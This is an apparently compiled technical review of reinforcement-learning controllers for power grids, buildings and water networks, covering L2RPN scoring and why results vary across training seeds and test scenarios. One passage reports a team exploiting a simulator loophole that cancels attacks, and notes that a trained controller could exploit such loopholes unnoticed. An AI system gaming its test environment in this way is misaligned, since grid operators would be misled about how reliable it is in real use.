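# Reliability of reinforcement-learning controllers for critical infrastructure: variation across training runs and test scenarios

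## How learned controllers for infrastructure are trained and scored

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error, using a numerical reward as feedback. Researchers have used it to train controllers for power grids, water pumps, heating and cooling plant in buildings, industrial processes and computer network defence. The controller reads measurements from the system, changes something (a switch, a valve, a temperature set point), then reads new measurements that depend partly on that change. Developers usually test a controller in simulated trials before connecting it to real equipment, and average the results into a score. That score depends partly on chance, and two teams that follow the same procedure can end up with different controllers and different scores.

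### A controller that reroutes power

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations to cities. Each line has a thermal limit, above which it overheats and sags. Operators cannot choose which lines the power takes, because physical laws determine how it spreads through the network, but they can change how the network is connected. In simulations, each substation usually has two busbars, conductors to which lines, generators and consumers attach, and power passes only between things on the same busbar. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which moving one end of a single line to the other busbar changes how two substations connect, shifts the flows and relieves an overload. Switching costs almost nothing, whereas paying a power station to change its output is expensive. Choosing a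 switching action is hard because there are so many. The 118-substation network designed for a competition in *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022) allows more than 70,000.

A controller for this grid acts every five simulated minutes. It first receives an observation of the grid. In this network, an observation is 4,295 numbers, including the flow on every line, the output of every generator and the maintenance schedule. The controller then picks an action: connect or disconnect a line, rearrange a substation, change what the generators produce, charge or discharge a battery, or do nothing. The simulator works out the state of the grid five minutes later and returns a new observation and a reward. An episode is a series of these steps, from the start until the grid fails or time runs out.

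Whoever designs the training also designs the reward. Serré and colleagues built an example controller for entrants to start from, and its reward was zero at every step until the episode ended, when it equalled the fraction of the episode that the grid had survived. The algorithm, meaning the training procedure with all its settings, looks for behaviour that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards,

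$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With their value of 0.999, a reward one week (2,016 steps) ahead keeps about 13% of its weight.

A learned controller is usually a neural network that turns the observation into an action or into a probability for each permitted action. A training run starts with random weights, which the algorithm adjusts as the network plays episodes. Serré and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm in which a second output of the network, the critic, predicts how much reward is still to come. PPO makes an action more probable if the rewards that follow exceed the prediction, and less probable if they fall short. It also limits how much any one update can change these probabilities, because a single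 bad update can ruin a network that performs reasonably well. After 10 million iterations, training stopped and the weights were fixed. The resulting network is the controller, which researchers also call the policy. The team trained 14 controllers this way, each in a separate run. These controllers adjusted batteries and renewable output but not substations, though controllers that reroute power are trained by the same process.

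Almost all controllers combine a neural network with rules. The example controller reconnects any line it can and otherwise acts only when a line reaches 99% of its limit, at which point it consults the neural network. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field by van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), reports that a winning entry in 2019 used a threshold of this kind and that every later solution has done the same. Published scores therefore measure the combined performance of the neural network and its rules.

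### Grid2Op and the competition score

Most of this work uses Grid2Op, an open-source Python simulator from RTE, the company that runs the French transmission grid. Since 2019 RTE has also run a competition series called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN). Grid2Op's rules imitate operating practice. A line that stays above its limit for three consecutive steps disconnects, and its flow moves to other lines, which may then overload. By default a controller may change one substation and one line per step, and must then wait before changing either again. The episode ends early if a consumer or generator loses its connection, if the grid splits into islands, or if the power-flow equations yield no solution.

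A scenario is one set of outside conditions for such an episode. It consists mainly of time series that give the consumption at every load and the planned output of every generator at each step for a week. RTE's software generates these from the company's own studies of weather and demand, so the data are realistic but synthetic. Each scenario also includes faults. The controller has advance notice of planned maintenance but not of disconnections by the "opponent", a routine that disconnects lines to imitate storms or sabotage. For the 2022 competition, the organisers gave entrants 32 years of scenarios to train on and kept the test scenarios hidden. CodaLab, the platform that hosted the contest, ran each team's last valid submission only once on the private set of 52 week-long scenarios.

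The 2022 score combines three costs: energy lost as heat in the lines, the controller's interventions, and blackouts. The cost of a blackout is the electricity left undelivered multiplied by its market price. It is much larger than the other two costs, so a controller that finishes a scenario always beats one that does not. The organisers rescaled the result to run from −100 to 100. A controller that does nothing at every step scores 0. One that completes every scenario scores 80, and it must also minimise losses and operating costs to reach 100.

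On the 2022 test scenarios, the do-nothing policy survives a median of 229 steps, about 19 hours. The best of Serré and colleagues' example controllers scored 26.80. Hassouna and colleagues reached a mean of 44.43 with a network that learned by imitating simulated outcomes instead of by reinforcement, and its median survival was 1,299 steps, or four and a half days of the seven. Two controllers with the same average score can also behave very differently, in ways that matter to a grid operator. A controller could average 40 by completing half the weeks and doing no better than the do-nothing policy in the rest, or by surviving part of the way through every week.

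Scores from different editions are not directly comparable. In the 2026 edition, the operating score counts for 80% and the share of available renewable energy that the controller uses counts for 20%. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes one of that edition's top five entries. The entry completed 184 of 208 validation scenarios for a score of 72.93, then 189 of 208 final scenarios for a score of 64.39. The team has not yet determined why the score fell when the controller completed more scenarios. The controller simulates candidate actions ten minutes ahead and takes the best one, without any learned decision rule. The team also tried learned components but detected no gain from them. The second- and third-placed entries of 2022 did not use learning either, although the winner combined a learned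 network with search. Learned grid controllers therefore face serious competition from conventional methods, and small differences in score matter to the debate over which to use.

L2RPN entrants choose their own inputs and action lists, so their results are weak evidence about which learning algorithm is better. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a benchmark built on Grid2Op with staff of RTE and of the British and German grid operators National Grid ESO and 50Hertz. Its 39 standard tasks use month-long episodes on networks of 14 to 118 substations, and its main measure is the survival rate, the fraction of the month for which the grid stays up. On the easiest version of the smallest network, PPO averaged 0.74 alone and 0.99 with an added rule to do nothing while all lines were below 95% of their limits. On a 118-substation network with maintenance, attacks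 and batteries, PPO scored 0.04 alone and 0.28 with the better of two such rules. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) extends the benchmark to several controllers that share one grid.

### Why infrastructure is not a game

Reinforcement learning became known for its success in Go, chess and video games, where a program can lose a million times without harm and then compete under exactly the rules it trained on. Infrastructure failures are rare and very expensive, and the conditions a controller meets in operation don't exactly match its training. *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures* (Ding and Pournaras, 2026) stresses that critical infrastructure must sustain or recover its critical functions even when parts of it are down. A test on ordinary weeks may contain few of the events that show whether a controller can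 do this. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) names brittleness under rare disturbances as one of the obstacles to using learned controllers in real power systems.

Conditions also change with the season, the day of the week and the state of the equipment. Serré and colleagues got worse results when they trained on all available scenarios than when they trained on a selection, and settled on a single week in February, when demand is high and the grid is hardest to run. Only a test on July scenarios can show whether a controller trained on one winter week can handle a July heatwave.

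Learned controllers are mostly trained in simulators, because an untrained network behaves erratically and few operators would allow that on live plant. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) justifies offline training on the grounds that a controller learning on the live system could breach service requirements or let equipment overheat. But simulators are expensive to build and never exact. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model of a factory heating network that was calibrated on real measurements. Over two days, its accumulated electricity figure was still off by 6% and its gas figure by 5%. When someone adds a boiler or the tariff changes, the model may need rework and the controller may need retraining.

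A simulator can also reward behaviour that would be worthless outside it. In the 2026 competition, the opponent cancels an attack on a region if one of the lines it might target there is already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues noticed this and had their controller keep one such line switched off in each region. Over 764 local scenarios, this cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised the number of completed scenarios from 679 to 706. Storms do not follow this rule, and the team notes that a less restricted attacker could exploit the lost redundancy. The team found and reported this loophole, but a network trained by trial and error could exploit one without anyone noticing.

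A researcher can train ten controllers and report their mean performance, which helps to evaluate the training method. But a utility usually installs only one controller, and its customers depend on that one, which may be more or less reliable than the average.

### Where learned controllers are in use

A few learned controllers have been deployed in real infrastructure, mostly in cooling and process plants. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found that field applications of reinforcement learning outside games, robotics and language-model training are rare and seldom well documented.

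Some of the better evidence comes from data-centre cooling. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained controllers on recorded data and tested them in a working data centre. Over 2,000 hours of experiments, the team measured savings of 14–21% in cooling energy and no breach of safety limits. In heavy industry, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) announced that several reinforcement-learning agents now directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa first trained the agents in a simulator and linked them to the plant's existing safety functions. The vendor's own early figures show 10–15% less use of steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the acid gas) and about 5% less use of electricity, but it says a detailed evaluation is still under way.

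Other projects have not gone that far. The factory heating controller that Lademann and colleagues analyse ran on the real network and kept it stable, but it performed markedly worse than in simulation. A conventional rule-based controller was set to take over whenever the temperature in a buffer tank left its permitted range. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) have connected a learned controller for hotel cooling valves to 104 units in "shadow" mode, which means that its advice is logged but not carried out. They report that they have not yet shown that it improves comfort or saves energy in a real building.

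For transmission grids, the evidence still comes almost entirely from simulation, so a good L2RPN score does not by itself justify installing a controller. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) states that learned controllers can do well on the benchmarks, but that human operators must be able to audit their recommendations before high-stakes use. Hassouna and colleagues intend their controller only to advise qualified staff. Marchesini and colleagues list what the simulators still lack, including real data, networks of hundreds to thousands of nodes, and systematic tests of the loss of any single component.

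### Three questions behind one score

People use a single score to answer three different questions. Suppose $J(c,s)$ is the average score of controller $c$ on scenario $s$ over many repetitions. An algorithm developer wants to know how well the algorithm performs on average, which is $\mathbb{E}_c\,\mathbb{E}_s[J(c,s)]$, with $c$ ranging over all the controllers the algorithm might produce. An operator with one trained controller $c_0$ only needs that controller's average, $\mathbb{E}_s[J(c_0,s)]$. Someone choosing between two controllers needs the difference, $\mathbb{E}_s[J(c_1,s)-J(c_2,s)]$, and someone choosing between two algorithms must also average over training runs. An algorithm that is worse on average may still have produced the better of the two controllers.

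The example controllers of 2022 show how easy it is to confuse the questions. The best agent, with thresholds tuned on validation scenarios, scored 26.80 on the test scenarios, but we can infer little from that score about what a fifteenth training run would produce. Serré and colleagues also built a mixture that simulates the proposals of all 14 networks at each step and carries out the most promising one. The mixture scored higher than the best single agent on the validation scenarios (23.58 to 22.46) but lower on the test scenarios (24.47 to 26.80). Either pair of scores, published alone, would have seemed to show which was better.

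Such scores depend on chance in three ways. First, random numbers set the network's starting weights, select its training scenarios and determine which actions it tries during training, so each training run produces a different controller. Second, the evaluation set is a finite sample of the weeks and faults that could occur on the grid, and a sample that happens to be hard lowers the scores. Third, some controllers draw their actions at random from learned probabilities, so they can act differently on two passes through the same scenario. Developers can remove this third source of randomness by always using the most probable action, though the result is strictly a different controller. A seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, may control any of the three, so a result reported over "five seeds" is hard to interpret unless readers know what the seeds controlled.

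## Why identical training setups produce different controllers

When two training runs of the same algorithm produce different controllers, developers usually attribute the difference to the seed. The training program uses this single number to generate many thousands of random numbers, which affect training in several ways.

### What a training seed changes

Because of its random starting weights, an untrained grid controller already prefers some switching actions to others, for no good reason.

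The seed also affects exploration. An algorithm such as PPO picks each action at random according to the network's current probabilities, which are close to even early in training. Van der Sar and colleagues gave the controller 133 permitted actions in their experiments on a 14-substation grid. If all were equally likely, two runs would have less than a 1% chance of trying the same action at the first overload.

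Training runs can also start with different scenarios. One may begin with several mild weeks, while another begins with a February week in which the opponent disconnects an important line within the first hour.

Finally, the seed sets the order in which the algorithm uses its data. The PPO setup of van der Sar and colleagues collects a batch of 1,024 decisions, shuffles them into groups of 256 and goes through the whole batch five times, adjusting the weights after each group. That makes 20 adjustments per batch and almost 2,000 over a run of 100,000 decisions. Each adjustment starts from the result of the previous one, so a different order gives slightly different weights. Algorithms that store old experience, such as deep Q-learning, draw random samples from it, with the same effect.

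### How a small difference grows

Image classifiers also start from random weights and see their data in random order, but their training data are fixed. In reinforcement learning, the controller's own actions determine what data the algorithm gets next. If $\theta_k$ stands for the network's weights after $k$ rounds of training, then

$$D_k \sim P(\,\cdot \mid \theta_k), \qquad \theta_{k+1} = U(\theta_k, D_k, \xi_k),$$

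where $D_k$ is the experience collected in that round, $U$ is the update rule and $\xi_k$ stands for the random numbers used in the update. A small change in $\theta_k$ changes which experience is likely, which changes $\theta_{k+1}$, and so on.

Suppose two runs meet the same overload on a Monday evening. By chance, the first tries a busbar change that relieves the overload, and the grid survives until Thursday. The second tries something useless, and the grid fails within minutes. The first run now has three days of data that the second lacks, including the morning peaks of Tuesday and Wednesday. Its algorithm makes the successful action more probable, so the next episodes tend to last longer and supply more data from late in the week. The second run keeps collecting data that stops at Monday evening. It may find the same action a few episodes later and catch up, or it may first learn behaviour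 that makes the action less likely.

Training runs that diverge early can still end up with similar scores if many routes lead to the same good behaviour. Their scores remain different when a run gets into a state from which the algorithm rarely recovers.

In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained standard image classifiers 100 times each and found that the gap between a near-worst and a near-best run was at most 5% of the possible score range. The gap was several times larger for many reinforcement-learning tasks. This fits the feedback explanation, since the classifiers also had random starting weights and shuffled data. The comparison is not a controlled test, though, because the tasks and scores also differ.

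### Repeating a seed and removing the variation

If all the random numbers come from known seeds and the software does everything in the same order, a second run should reproduce the first exactly. Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) tested this in *GzDRL* with Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator. Most programs that connect a learning algorithm to Gazebo exchange messages through separate software with varying delays, so an action may reach the simulated robot several physics steps late in one run and fewer in the next. Over 100 trials from the same starting state, a setup of this kind produced trajectories that drifted apart. The team's own system, which runs the simulator and the learning algorithm in one process, produced practically the same trajectory every time.

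They then trained a simulated drone to hover, using PPO for 500,000 steps. Five runs with the same seed produced controllers with identical weights, and each scored 18.43. Five runs with different seeds had a mean score of 18.08 and a standard deviation of 1.27, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 7.05%.

The zero spread in the first group shows that the software is reproducible, which helps with finding bugs and checking published results. It doesn't show how much the algorithm's controllers vary, because five copies of one run contain no more information than one. The 7.05% measures only part of that variation. Haridevan and colleagues kept the environment seed fixed in both groups and switched off random changes to the drone's physical properties, so the figure leaves out the effect of different conditions between runs.

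In practice, training runs with identical settings often differ. Graphics processors add up long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs. Because computers round after each addition, a different order can change the last digits of the total. Even an error of one part in ten million enters the same feedback loop as any other difference.

For *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained driving controllers in simulators and repeated five racing-track runs, each with its configuration unchanged. The return (the total reward per episode) differed between an original run and its repeat by as much as 47% over the part of training that both completed. In four of the five pairs, the collision cost differed more than twofold at some point.

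In a second simulator, MetaDrive, Tetteh and Fleming trained two groups of controllers with the same configuration and compared the share of test episodes with very high collision costs. On the four training seeds that the groups had in common, the shares differed by 11.5 percentage points. Their proposed method had improved the same measure by 12.2 points, only slightly more than the difference between these identically configured groups. They therefore treat the direction of the improvement as detectable but its size as imprecise. At least two possible sources of divergence were outside the training seed's control, since their computing cluster mixed different models of graphics processor and MetaDrive can redraw the traffic at every reset, whatever the scenario seed.

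### Starting weights explain little

People often blame differences between runs on the starting weights, because these are the most obvious source of randomness. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger, 2021) tested this explanation on an algorithm that was then among the best at controlling simulated robots from camera images. The study used the five tasks on which the algorithm's results had varied most relative to their average, so its figures describe bad cases rather than typical ones.

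For each task, the researchers made ten combinations of starting weights and first experience, the data that a program collects by acting at random before learning begins. They started two runs from each combination. Later exploration, the simulator's random numbers and the samples drawn for updates were independent between the two runs. They measured the correlation between the paired runs' scores throughout training.

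That correlation has a simple interpretation. If $Y$ is a run's score and $Z$ is everything the two runs share, it equals

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z]\right)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)},$$

the fraction of the variance between runs that the shared ingredients explain. A value of 1 would mean that the starting point decides the outcome, and 0 would mean that it has no effect on the average outcome. On all five tasks the correlation was close to zero. Ten pairs per task give only a rough estimate, so the experiment cannot exclude a modest effect, but it does count heavily against the idea that some starting weights are lucky and others doomed.

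Researchers who report variance "over initialisations" have usually changed the seed for the whole training process, so the variance combines the effects of initial weights, exploration, scenarios and data order. The term "initialisation variance" is therefore misleading, and it wrongly suggests that reusing the starting weights of a good run would produce another good run. In Bjorck and colleagues' experiment, a new run from the same weights and the same first data was about as unpredictable as any other.

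On a task in which a simulated figure learns to walk, most of 40 training runs succeeded and finished with similar scores. In a few runs, the controller had learned nothing after 500 episodes, and in most of those it had still learned nothing after 1,000. These failures accounted for most of the variance in scores on that task.

Bjorck and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the differences between runs. Replacing some of a good controller's actions with random ones lowered its score only gradually, so the walking task did not demand unusual precision. Starting with an image-processing network that had already learned useful features did not eliminate the differences. The noise from testing each controller on only a few episodes was small compared with the differences between runs.

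They traced the cause to how the controller produces its actions. The network's last step applies the function $\tanh$, which squeezes each output into the range from −1 to 1. For large inputs this function is almost flat, so changing the weights hardly changes the action, and the algorithm gets almost no signal about which way to adjust them. In the failed runs, the inputs to $\tanh$ had become so large that the controller pushed every joint to its limit nearly all the time. The successful runs began in the same state but recovered.

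Controllers that set a continuous quantity, such as heating power or pump speed, often use the same squeezing function and could have the same fault. A grid controller that picks from a list of switching actions doesn't use this function, so if its training runs fail, the cause is probably different.

### What a hundred runs look like

Most studies train too few controllers to show how results are distributed across runs. Tanaka and Mahmood ran PPO and another popular algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks, or 11,800 runs in total. Each PPO run trained for 10 million steps and each SAC run for 1 million.

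People who summarise runs by a mean and a standard deviation often loosely assume that the results are normally distributed. Tanaka and Mahmood tested this for each combination of algorithm and task. Only about 32% of these sets of results were compatible with a normal distribution, compared with the roughly 95% expected if all of them were normal. Some of the others had a single peak with a long tail on one side, and some had two separate peaks.

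The two-peaked results matter most to anyone who has to install a controller. On a task in which PPO must swing a pendulum upright, 30% of the runs failed and scored around zero, while the rest formed a second group with much higher scores. The average over both groups describes no controller that the algorithm produced, and the standard deviation does not help much. If a fraction $p$ of runs score 0 and the others score $S$, the mean is $(1-p)S$ and the standard deviation is $S\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With $p = 0.3$, a band of one standard deviation around the mean runs from $0.24S$ to $1.16S$, which leaves out all the failed runs and extends above the best score. In this simplified case, the band misses the failures whenever fewer than half of the runs fail. Tanaka and Mahmood saw the same problem in the actual results on the pendulum task.

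Scores can also vary widely even when no run fails outright. On a task in which a simulated figure learns to stand up, individual PPO runs scored from about 200 to 900 out of 1,000.

Tanaka and Mahmood score each run by its average return over the whole of training, so a run that learns slowly scores lower even if its final controller is just as good. They also calculated results for the last 100,000 steps only, which are closer to what a buyer of the finished controller would get. On the 21 tasks where every algorithm could learn something, the average gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs of PPO and SAC was wider in those last steps than over the whole of training. It rose from 29% to 33% of the possible range for PPO, and from 20% to 25% for SAC.

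### Design changes that narrow the spread

Bjorck and colleagues tried several small changes to stop the outputs from growing too large. The table gives some of their results, averaged over the five difficult tasks, with the standard deviation on the walking task in the last column. The "actor" is the network that chooses actions.

| Change | Mean score | Standard deviation | Standard deviation, walking task |
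|---|---|---|---|
| None | 405 | 181 | 350 |
| Fix the size of the last hidden layer's output, actor and critic | 568 | 92 | 7 |
| The same, actor only | 478 | 84 | 8 |
| Penalise large outputs before the squeezing step | 468 | 100 | 15 |
| Layer normalisation (rescale the values within each layer) | 507 | 142 | 14 |
| Spectral normalisation (limit how strongly a layer can amplify its input) | 279 | 105 | 128 |
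| Raise the learning rate gradually at the start | 384 | 169 | 423 |
| Cap the size of each update's gradient at 1 | 351 | 188 | 425 |
| Start with smaller weights in the last layer | 279 | 199 | 444 |

Changes that act directly on the size of the outputs nearly eliminated the failed walking runs, while general-purpose stabilisers such as gradient clipping did not. Spectral normalisation cut the spread by more than a third, but it also cut the mean score by almost a third, so the lower spread was not an improvement.

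A combined version kept the last hidden layer's output at a fixed size, penalised large outputs and added an extra training signal for the image-processing network. Across 40 runs per task, it raised the mean score from 405 to 594 and lowered the standard deviation from 181 to 82. With two further changes, aimed mainly at tasks where rewards are rare, the average standard deviation across 21 tasks fell to less than a third of the original. Much of the variation therefore came from a fault that engineers could repair. However, results got worse on two of the 21 tasks under the combined version, and Bjorck and colleagues tested only one type of algorithm.

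Tanaka and Mahmood show why that restriction matters. They applied two of the same changes, layer normalisation and fixing the size of the last hidden layer's output, to PPO and SAC. For PPO, the changes narrowed the spread or raised typical performance, and combining them worked particularly well. For SAC, the spread mostly stayed the same or grew. One possible reason is that SAC already rewards a controller for varying its actions, which discourages it from staying at the limits, but neither paper tests this. Tanaka and Mahmood also kept each algorithm's default settings, and a retuned SAC might respond differently.

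Changing the algorithm can have a larger effect. TD-MPC learns a model of how the system responds and uses it to plan a few steps ahead. In the same comparison, its gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs averaged 12%, well below the gaps for PPO and SAC. Its typical scores were also higher, even though it trained on less data. Its successor, TD-MPC2, had almost the same typical score but a wider gap of 18%. An algorithm with a small gap can still perform poorly on some tasks. On 17 of 48 tasks, even a near-best TD-MPC run scored below 200 out of 1,000.

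An algorithm can perform better on average without being more consistent from run to run. Tanaka and Mahmood compared the original deep Q-network with Rainbow, a later algorithm that combines several improvements to it, on five Atari games. Overall, Rainbow's near-worst runs beat the deep Q-network's near-best ones, but relative to the range of possible scores, its runs varied about as much.

### Evidence from grids, buildings and water networks

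There is much less published evidence on variation between runs for infrastructure. In their grid experiments, van der Sar and colleagues trained PPO with five seeds for each configuration. Their standard version completed an average of 78.6% of the test episodes on the 14-substation grid without attacks. Shaded bands on the training curves roughly show how the runs differed, but the results tables contain only averages over the five controllers. The average would be 78.6% if four controllers each completed 98% of episodes and one completed 1%, but also if all five completed close to 79%, and a grid operator would care a great deal which was true.

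The team's comparisons are also hard to judge without the spread across runs. The average rose from 78.6% to 92.8% when the controller received only measurements of how heavily each line was loaded. A controller that combined the best features from each experiment averaged 94.0%, but returning to the original measurements or dropping one of the training features raised this to more than 97%. Van der Sar and colleagues suggest that the features may interact in unexpected ways. Ordinary variation among five runs could also produce differences of a few points, and the averages alone are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

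In *Near-optimal Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Data for Zone Temperature Control*, Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2022) trained ten controllers with different seeds to heat and cool one bedroom of a real apartment in Switzerland, using a simulation fitted to more than three years of measurements. The reward penalized discomfort and energy use, so scores closer to zero are better. Most controllers reached a best score between −2.25 and −2.3, but one never did better than −2.51, a penalty roughly 10% larger.

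Some of the other runs collapsed temporarily during training and then recovered. Di Natale and colleagues avoided the effects of these collapses by keeping the best version of each controller instead of the last. A developer who stopped training after a fixed number of steps could have ended up with a controller that had collapsed and not yet recovered. Di Natale and colleagues also reported the median of the ten controllers to limit the influence of the bad one. The median is a sensible summary of the method's typical result, but it doesn't reflect how the bad controller would perform in a building.

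One poor run in ten is too little data to estimate precisely how often poor runs occur. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.3% to 45%. Tanaka and Mahmood's 30 failures in 100 pendulum runs give a narrower interval, about 21% to 40%.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems*, Hajgató, Paál and Gyires-Tóth (2020) trained controllers to set pump speeds in two simulated water networks from pressure readings. The learned controller achieved more than 98% of the efficiency of the best conventional optimiser and was about twice as fast. This figure is reported without a range across separately trained controllers, so it doesn't show how well a controller from another training run would perform. Chance also affects several of the conventional methods in the comparison, including random search and differential evolution,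 because they use random numbers.

The robotics results can't simply fill this gap, because grid controllers choose from lists of actions and fixed rules handle the quiet periods. Those rules might hide differences between networks, or the differences might appear only in emergencies. The arithmetic of small samples still applies, however. If one training run in ten fails badly, a set of five runs will contain no failures 59% of the time. Even at the pendulum task's 30% failure rate, about one in six such sets would contain none.

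## How the choice of test scenarios changes the score

A trained controller's weights are fixed, but its score still depends on the weeks, faults and attacks in the test. In one grid study, a single trained network scored from 42 to 59 on the same 24 weeks when only the simulator's random numbers changed.

### What an evaluation set contains

An evaluation set starts from recorded or generated time series of things the controller cannot influence, such as demand, weather and market prices. Recordings are realistic but scarce, since ten years of records contain only about 520 weeks. A generator can supply any number of weeks, but only of the kinds its designers built in.

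Testers then add faults and, as in L2RPN, planned maintenance and attacks. Manczak, Viebahn and van Hoof (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control*, used 1,000 time series, each 28 days long and modelled on French load and generation, for a 14-substation grid. In the harder version of their test, the simulator disconnects one of five lines at random twice a day and reconnects it four hours later.

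An environment seed determines the random details, such as which line fails and when. Grid researchers often use "scenario" for the time series alone, so their "24 scenarios" are 24 weeks, each of which can be run with many different sets of faults. In other simulators, the seed determines the time series too. In *Scheduling of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kwon and Kim (2026) trained controllers to trade electricity for a plant that pumps water uphill when power is cheap and releases it through turbines when power is expensive. Their simulator generates a whole day of prices, including random spikes, from a seed.

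Adding faults to the test scenarios can overturn a result. Manczak and colleagues included a greedy agent, which simulates every permitted action one step ahead and takes the best. Without outages, all the agents, including the greedy one, completed more than 85% of the test scenarios. With outages, the greedy agent completed none. Because it follows a fixed rule and isn't trained, the change in test conditions alone explains the drop. The learned agents, which the team trained afresh for the harder setting, survived 2.6 to 5.6 times as long as the greedy one. Someone who saw only the results without outages could reasonably conclude that this grid hardly needs a learned controller.

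A score on a particular evaluation set also differs from performance in general. If $w$ stands for a week's time series and $z$ for the faults that occur in it, then the average of controller $c$ on $n$ chosen weeks is

$$J_{\text{set}}(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_z\big[J(c, w_i, z)\big],$$

while its average over all the weeks it might face is

$$J_{\text{pop}}(c) = \mathbb{E}_w\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[J(c, w, z)\big].$$

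A grid operator needs $J_{\text{pop}}$, because next winter will not repeat the test weeks, whereas $J_{\text{set}}$ is enough for a competition organiser, because every entrant faces the same weeks. Running more environment seeds improves the estimate of $J_{\text{set}}$, but beyond a certain point only testing on more weeks improves the estimate of $J_{\text{pop}}$. For example, if a controller's average result varies between weeks with a standard deviation of 30 points, its average over 24 randomly chosen weeks has a standard error of at least $30/\sqrt{24}$, or about 6 points, however many seeds the tester runs.

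### The same 24 weeks under 30 seeds

In *Managing power grids through topology actions*, Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023) compared six agents on the 24 test weeks of a 2020 L2RPN competition. The grid was one region of the 118-substation network, and an opponent could disconnect any of ten lines. While preparing the comparison, they noticed that scores depended strongly on the environment seed, so they drew 30 seeds at random and ran every agent on all 24 weeks under each seed, for 720 episodes per agent.

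Five of the agents involve no learning. One does nothing, and another ranks switching actions by rules that encode engineers' knowledge. A third, taken from the competition's second-place entry, uses simulation to pick the best of 208 preselected actions. Lehna and colleagues improved this agent to make the fourth, which prefers actions that would keep the grid stable even if another line failed (N-1 security). The fifth also returns substations to their original arrangement in quiet periods. The sixth agent is a neural network trained first to imitate the best rule-based agent and then with PPO. It keeps the rules for reconnecting lines and restoring substations.

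Each agent has 30 scores, one per seed, on the competition scale from −100 to 100:

| Agent | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Expert rules | 26.45 | 4.52 | 16.95 | 35.96 |
| Original rule-based agent | 38.44 | 4.19 | 30.46 | 47.42 |
| With N-1 actions | 41.88 | 4.11 | 34.54 | 51.61 |
| With N-1 actions and restoring | 48.90 | 4.67 | 41.80 | 58.23 |
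| Learned agent | 49.12 | 4.08 | 41.82 | 58.69 |

The learned agent's best and worst scores are almost 17 points apart, although its weights and the 24 weeks were the same for every seed. The agent adds no randomness because it tries actions in order of their learned probability until simulation shows that one is acceptable. The do-nothing agent's score doesn't vary because the scale sets it to zero for every seed.

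A single seed could easily have given the wrong ranking. If one team had tested the original rule-based agent and another had tested the version with N-1 actions, each on a seed it picked itself, the worse agent would have scored higher about 28% of the time, assuming the scores are roughly normal.

Lehna and colleagues used Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming equal spreads, to check whether the learned agent was really better than the best rule-based one. Anyone can repeat the calculation from the table. The difference between the means is 0.22, and its standard error is

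$$\sqrt{\frac{4.08^2}{30} + \frac{4.67^2}{30}} \approx 1.13.$$

Dividing gives $t \approx 0.19$, with about 57 degrees of freedom. If the two true means were equal, a difference at least this large would occur about 85% of the time. The published p-value is 0.8454, and the discrepancy comes from rounding in the table.

This result doesn't prove that the agents are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2.0 to 2.5 points, so either agent could be two points better on these weeks. Welch's test also treats the two sets of scores as independent, although both agents faced the same seeds. A paired comparison would account for this. The test did clearly separate the rule-based agents from one another, with a p-value of 0.0022 for the smallest gap.

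Each of the six agents was one fixed controller, so we cannot learn anything about retraining from the 30 seeds. The comparison therefore concerns one particular network and one set of rules, and is weak evidence on whether reinforcement learning beats rules on this grid.

Every agent did much worse in the weeks from November to March than in summer. The learned agent completed four of the 24 weeks under all 30 seeds, two in late May and two in late July. The best rule-based agent also completed four weeks under every seed, and no other agent completed any.

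A controller that survives longer in summer weeks than in winter weeks scores higher on an evaluation set with more summer weeks. If it survives 90% of an average summer week and 40% of an average winter week, it averages 65% on a set with equal numbers of each and 77.5% on a set with three summer weeks for every winter week.

Even the simulator version can affect the score. The second-placed competition entry also included a learned agent, which had scored 52.42 on the competition's online data. When Lehna and colleagues ran this agent in a newer version of Grid2Op, it did poorly under all 30 seeds.

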